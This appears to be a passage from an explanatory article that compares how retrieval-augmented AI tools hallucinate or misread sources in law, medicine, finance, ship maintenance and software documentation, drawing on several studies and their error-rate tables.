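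The test had 202 questions about US law. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original labels, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original labels on 85.4 percent of them (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

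An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Magesh and colleagues call the second fault misgrounding. Their example is an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The source also had to be valid law for the question. By the same standard, "45 N·m" from the 2019 pump manual would be a hallucination even if the model copied it exactly. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

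| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions. All three tools hallucinated less often, but Practical Law's rate was low mostly because of questions it didn't fully answer. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own legal editors, not cases or statutes. Direct answers from Westlaw and Practical Law were not significantly more trustworthy than those from GPT-4. The comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-4, because it was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

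Length probably accounts for some of Westlaw's errors. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law.

Each tool displays the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and infer what had gone wrong. The next table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer, which can have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
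|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread the source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Court opinions are easy to misread because they describe arguments and rules that the court then rejects. Asked about camping on public land, Lexis+ AI said that a Missouri law makes it a crime and cited *Byrd v. State*. That opinion describes the law only because the court was striking it down, but a checker that reads only the matching sentences could pass the answer. Westlaw's answer about *Robers v. United States* stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court held.

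Westlaw also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes the answer first, then adds citations and leaves out any case marked as overruled. The user then sees the bad rule but not the link that would have shown the case was overruled. A pump maker's filter for superseded manuals could have the same fault if it deleted the citation to the 2019 edition but left that edition's "45 N·m" in the answer.

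Both vendors disputed the results. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site. The article also quotes a critic who complained that the companies relied on unpublished data. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first version of the study came out.

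LexisNexis released a new version of its product and said that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. That promise holds only if a citation counts as hallucination-free whenever it links to a real document, regardless of what the document says. The promise may have failed even by that standard, because one user reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, so the error rates of 17 to 33 percent don't estimate how often lawyers met errors in daily work. They were still high enough to refute the claim that RAG had solved the problem. The products have since changed, so these rates shouldn't be quoted for current versions.

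### Legal systems and a court case in 2026

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) covers newer models but no commercial products. It analyses eight research systems that combine lexical or dense retrieval with one of four language models. All eight answered the 317 questions from the researchers' earlier benchmark on the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Six also answered 142 new questions from an outside legal expert, half on each law.

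The next table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

| System | GDPR, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, benchmark | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, lexical | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5, dense | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4, lexical | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
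| GPT-4, dense | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexical | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carry over to the new questions. The small Llama model did generally do worst on both sets, but the conclusion doesn't hold for GPT-5 with lexical retrieval. It had the lowest rate on the civil-code benchmark, 8.3 percent, and tied for the second highest on the expert's questions, at 33.8 percent. That difference is too large to be chance, so a company that picked its system from the benchmark alone could have been badly misled.

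Most of the faulty answers were wrong in only one or two places. On the GDPR benchmark, GPT-5 with lexical retrieval wrote about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5 percent of these claims were hallucinated, but 30 of the 149 answers contained at least one. Fifteen of those 30 contained exactly one, so a lawyer checking them would have to find a single bad claim among many good ones.

The lowest rates need caution, though. The researchers also report a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims, so it should never be higher than the ordinary rate. But for GPT-4 with dense retrieval on the expert's GDPR questions, the stricter rate is 18.3 percent and the ordinary rate is 4.2 percent. The two measures must use different comparisons, so 4.2 percent can't be taken as that system's full error rate. The labels also came from automatic evaluation, which had missed most contradictions of the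 law in the earlier benchmark study.

The two legal studies had opposite results on questions with false premises. One such question in the benchmark assumes that companies must submit their assessments to a public registry, which the GDPR doesn't require. Among the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with lexical retrieval hallucinated on 30.8 percent of those with a false premise and 15.6 percent of the general ones. When Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial tools, the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. This may be partly because, only on these questions, the researchers marked a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

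Errors from commercial tools have also reached the courts. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Farris* on a lawyer's brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool newer than those in the 2024 test. LLRX reports that the brief cited real authorities but included false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to staff, and the court held that he had fallen short of his professional duty.

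An exact-quote check would probably have caught the false quotations, but not a real quotation used to support a misleading argument. One case also can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, because nobody has counted the briefs without them.

### Medicine

A large language model has usually learned a good deal of medicine in training, so retrieval helps it less with clinical questions than with questions about a pump manual. A bad passage can also do more harm, because the model would have answered more of the clinical questions correctly without it.

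Hyunjae Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, an evaluation in which 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgments. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Some of the questions came from real patients, and the rest were in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

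The experts judged the search separately from the answers. Only 22 percent of the first 16 passages were relevant, or between three and four per question. The models used only 27 to 49 percent of the relevant passages they received, and only 41 to 43 percent of the passages they used were relevant. Retrieval lowered factual accuracy by up to 6 percent and completeness by up to 5 percent, compared with the same models working without documents.

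Filtering out weak passages and rewording the search queries repaired much of this, raising scores on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions by up to 12 and 8.2 percent. Adding a basic search to a model that already knows the subject can harm its medical answers, but retrieval therefore isn't harmful to them in general.

Both models are old now, and irrelevant text would probably affect a current model's answers less. A current model would also answer more medical questions correctly without retrieval, so it is hard to guess whether retrieval would help it more or less.

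### Finance

In finance, using the right number from a document is harder than finding the document. *FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,026 questions in Chinese and English about 1,009 documents, including company reports, investment research and government bulletins. It compared two retrieval systems with two AI agents, Codex and Claude Code, using several language models.

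When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many came after the system had already retrieved at least part of the right evidence. It might read the wrong row of the right table, or find a paragraph about the right company but the wrong year. In questions that compared numbers, four mistakes recurred:

- comparing figures from periods that don't match
- confusing a percentage change with a change in percentage points
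- using a figure for the whole company instead of one division
- losing the minus sign in a cash-flow table

Confusing percent with percentage points can cause a large error. If a profit margin rises from 10 to 12 percent, it has risen by 2 percentage points but by 20 percent. An answer that mixes these up can still quote both margins correctly and cite the right table. A lost minus sign is worse, because it makes money leaving the company look like money coming in.

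Cheng and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred, so their analysis can't show that reading errors outnumber search errors. Nandula's test on SEC filings found many similar reading errors, but it supplied the pages, so no search was involved. Seekr's test on Treasury statements did include a search, and there the search did more damage than the reading.

Answers could also be faithful but leave out most of what the user needed. On Chinese questions that asked for a plan, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 83.5 out of 100 for faithfulness but 32.8 for covering the required points.

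The agents improved the scores modestly. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 60.6 for accuracy on the Chinese tasks and 63.0 on the English ones. PageIndex, a retrieval system that preserves the page layout, reached 59.0 and 60.3 with the slightly older GPT-5.4. Codex used nearly three times as many tokens per question and took 47 seconds, compared with 12 for PageIndex. Codex had a much larger advantage on government bulletins, where it scored 70.4 and PageIndex scored 37.7, perhaps because those questions involve connecting policies in the text with amounts and dates elsewhere.

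None of these scores is a reliable error rate. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers. The paper also reports two different scores for Claude Code with Sonnet 5 on the Chinese questions: 76.0 when they are grouped by document type and 58.2 when they are grouped by task type. When people reviewed samples of 50 question-and-answer pairs, the scores for correctness and completeness ranged from 92 for one sample to 0 for the government bulletins. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some reference answers may need more careful calibration. If so, the agent's score of 70.4 on the bulletins is also in doubt.

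### Engineering

The wording of the question matters most when many procedures look alike. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) worked with manuals from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*. One of the company's naval systems has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures, and different faults often share a symptom. For example, if a pump's vibration readings are missing, the operator may need the procedure for checking a cable or the one for replacing the sensor.

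The researchers picked 25 sets of symptoms and asked about each in four ways, using either the manual's own terms or more general synonyms, and either naming the right manual or not. The search returned four chunks of at most 1,000 characters.

When queries used the manual's terms, the right procedure was among the four retrieved chunks 41 percent of the time, usually in first place. With synonyms, this fell to 19 percent. For five of the 25 problems, the search did not find the right chunk in any run, even with the manual's terms. With synonyms, this rose to seven problems.

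To see how this affected the answers, the researchers manually checked those from the best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

| Question | All steps, nothing extra | All steps plus extra ones | Some steps missing | Wrong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, manual named | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Synonyms, manual named | 9 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Manual's terms, manual not named | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
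| Synonyms, manual not named | 3 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Each row covers 25 answers. Even with the best wording, only nine contained exactly the documented steps. The paper doesn't say whether the extra steps were harmful, but the operator of a ship's fire pump would want to know which steps came from the manual. The samples are also small, so two wrong answers out of 25 are compatible with a true error rate of 2 to 25 percent.

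Sixteen complete answers seems surprisingly high, given that the search found the right chunk only 41 percent of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the search figure covers all the settings, while the table covers only the best ones. But the model could also fill in steps from similar procedures. When Rossi and colleagues removed the correct procedure from the collection and left only its symptoms, the model still gave all the steps in nine of 25 answers to the best-worded questions, and gave the wrong procedure in 13.

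The researchers consider adapted procedures useful when a fault has no documented procedure. Adapted procedures are also risky because the operator can't tell them from documented ones without opening the source. The researchers recommend showing the sources with every answer and clearly marking what the model has inferred.

Automatic grading missed much of the problem. Three language models scored far more answers than were checked by hand, rating each for similarity to the correct procedure, and vague wording lowered those scores only slightly. In the hand-checked answers, vague wording raised the number of wrong answers from two to 14. The hand grading was also limited, because the graders were researchers and not the shipbuilder's own engineers.

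In software documentation, a command with one wrong character may not work at all. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) tested small Llama models that they had trained further on questions about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. For each of two models, they took 50 answers that didn't fully match the reference and classified them by hand.

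| Error | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexact command, setting, version or name | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Incomplete answer | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Search missed the evidence | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Claim beyond the evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The larger model left out less, so errors of precision made up a larger share of its errors. This doesn't show that it made more of them overall, because the researchers took the same number of faulty answers from each model.

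The 53 percent is a share of imperfect answers, not all answers, and Palnikov and Gavrilova's sampling method probably raised it. About 60 percent of the test questions required an exact string. The sample also included any answer whose wording differed from the reference, and none of the four categories fit an answer that was correct but worded differently. Still, only 19 of the 100 cases were search failures, so better retrieval alone would have fixed fewer than a fifth of them.

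### Which failures dominate

The tests suggest different weak points in each field, but they measured them against different totals.

| Test | Leading failure | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Lexis+ AI | Search missed the best sources | 47% | Hallucinated answers |
| Law, Westlaw | Model misread the source or reasoned badly | 61% | Hallucinated answers |
| Medicine | Passage not relevant | 78% | Retrieved passages |
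| Finance | Wrong row, period, unit or sign | Not counted | |
| Ship maintenance, manual's terms | Search missed the procedure | 59% | Searches |
| Software documentation | Inexact command or value | 53% | Answers that differed from the reference |

The search failure figures of 59 percent for ship maintenance and 19 percent for software documentation can't be compared. The ship maintenance figure includes every failed search, even when the model still gave a useful answer, while the software documentation figure includes only those that led to an imperfect answer.

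The two legal tools differ from each other as much as some of the fields do. On the same questions and under the same rules, bad reasoning contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's. A law firm that copied a remedy from a firm using a different tool could easily fix the wrong part of its own system.

Some differences seem to come from the documents themselves. A case's text stays the same after the case is overruled, so a legal retrieval system needs a record of each source's status. It also needs to distinguish the court's decision from one side's argument. A financial figure means little without its row, period and unit. Maintenance procedures share so many symptoms that the operator's wording can determine which procedure the search finds. Rossi and colleagues therefore recommend training operators in the manuals' terminology. A pump manual has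 all three problems, with superseded editions, tables of values and several names for the same bolt.
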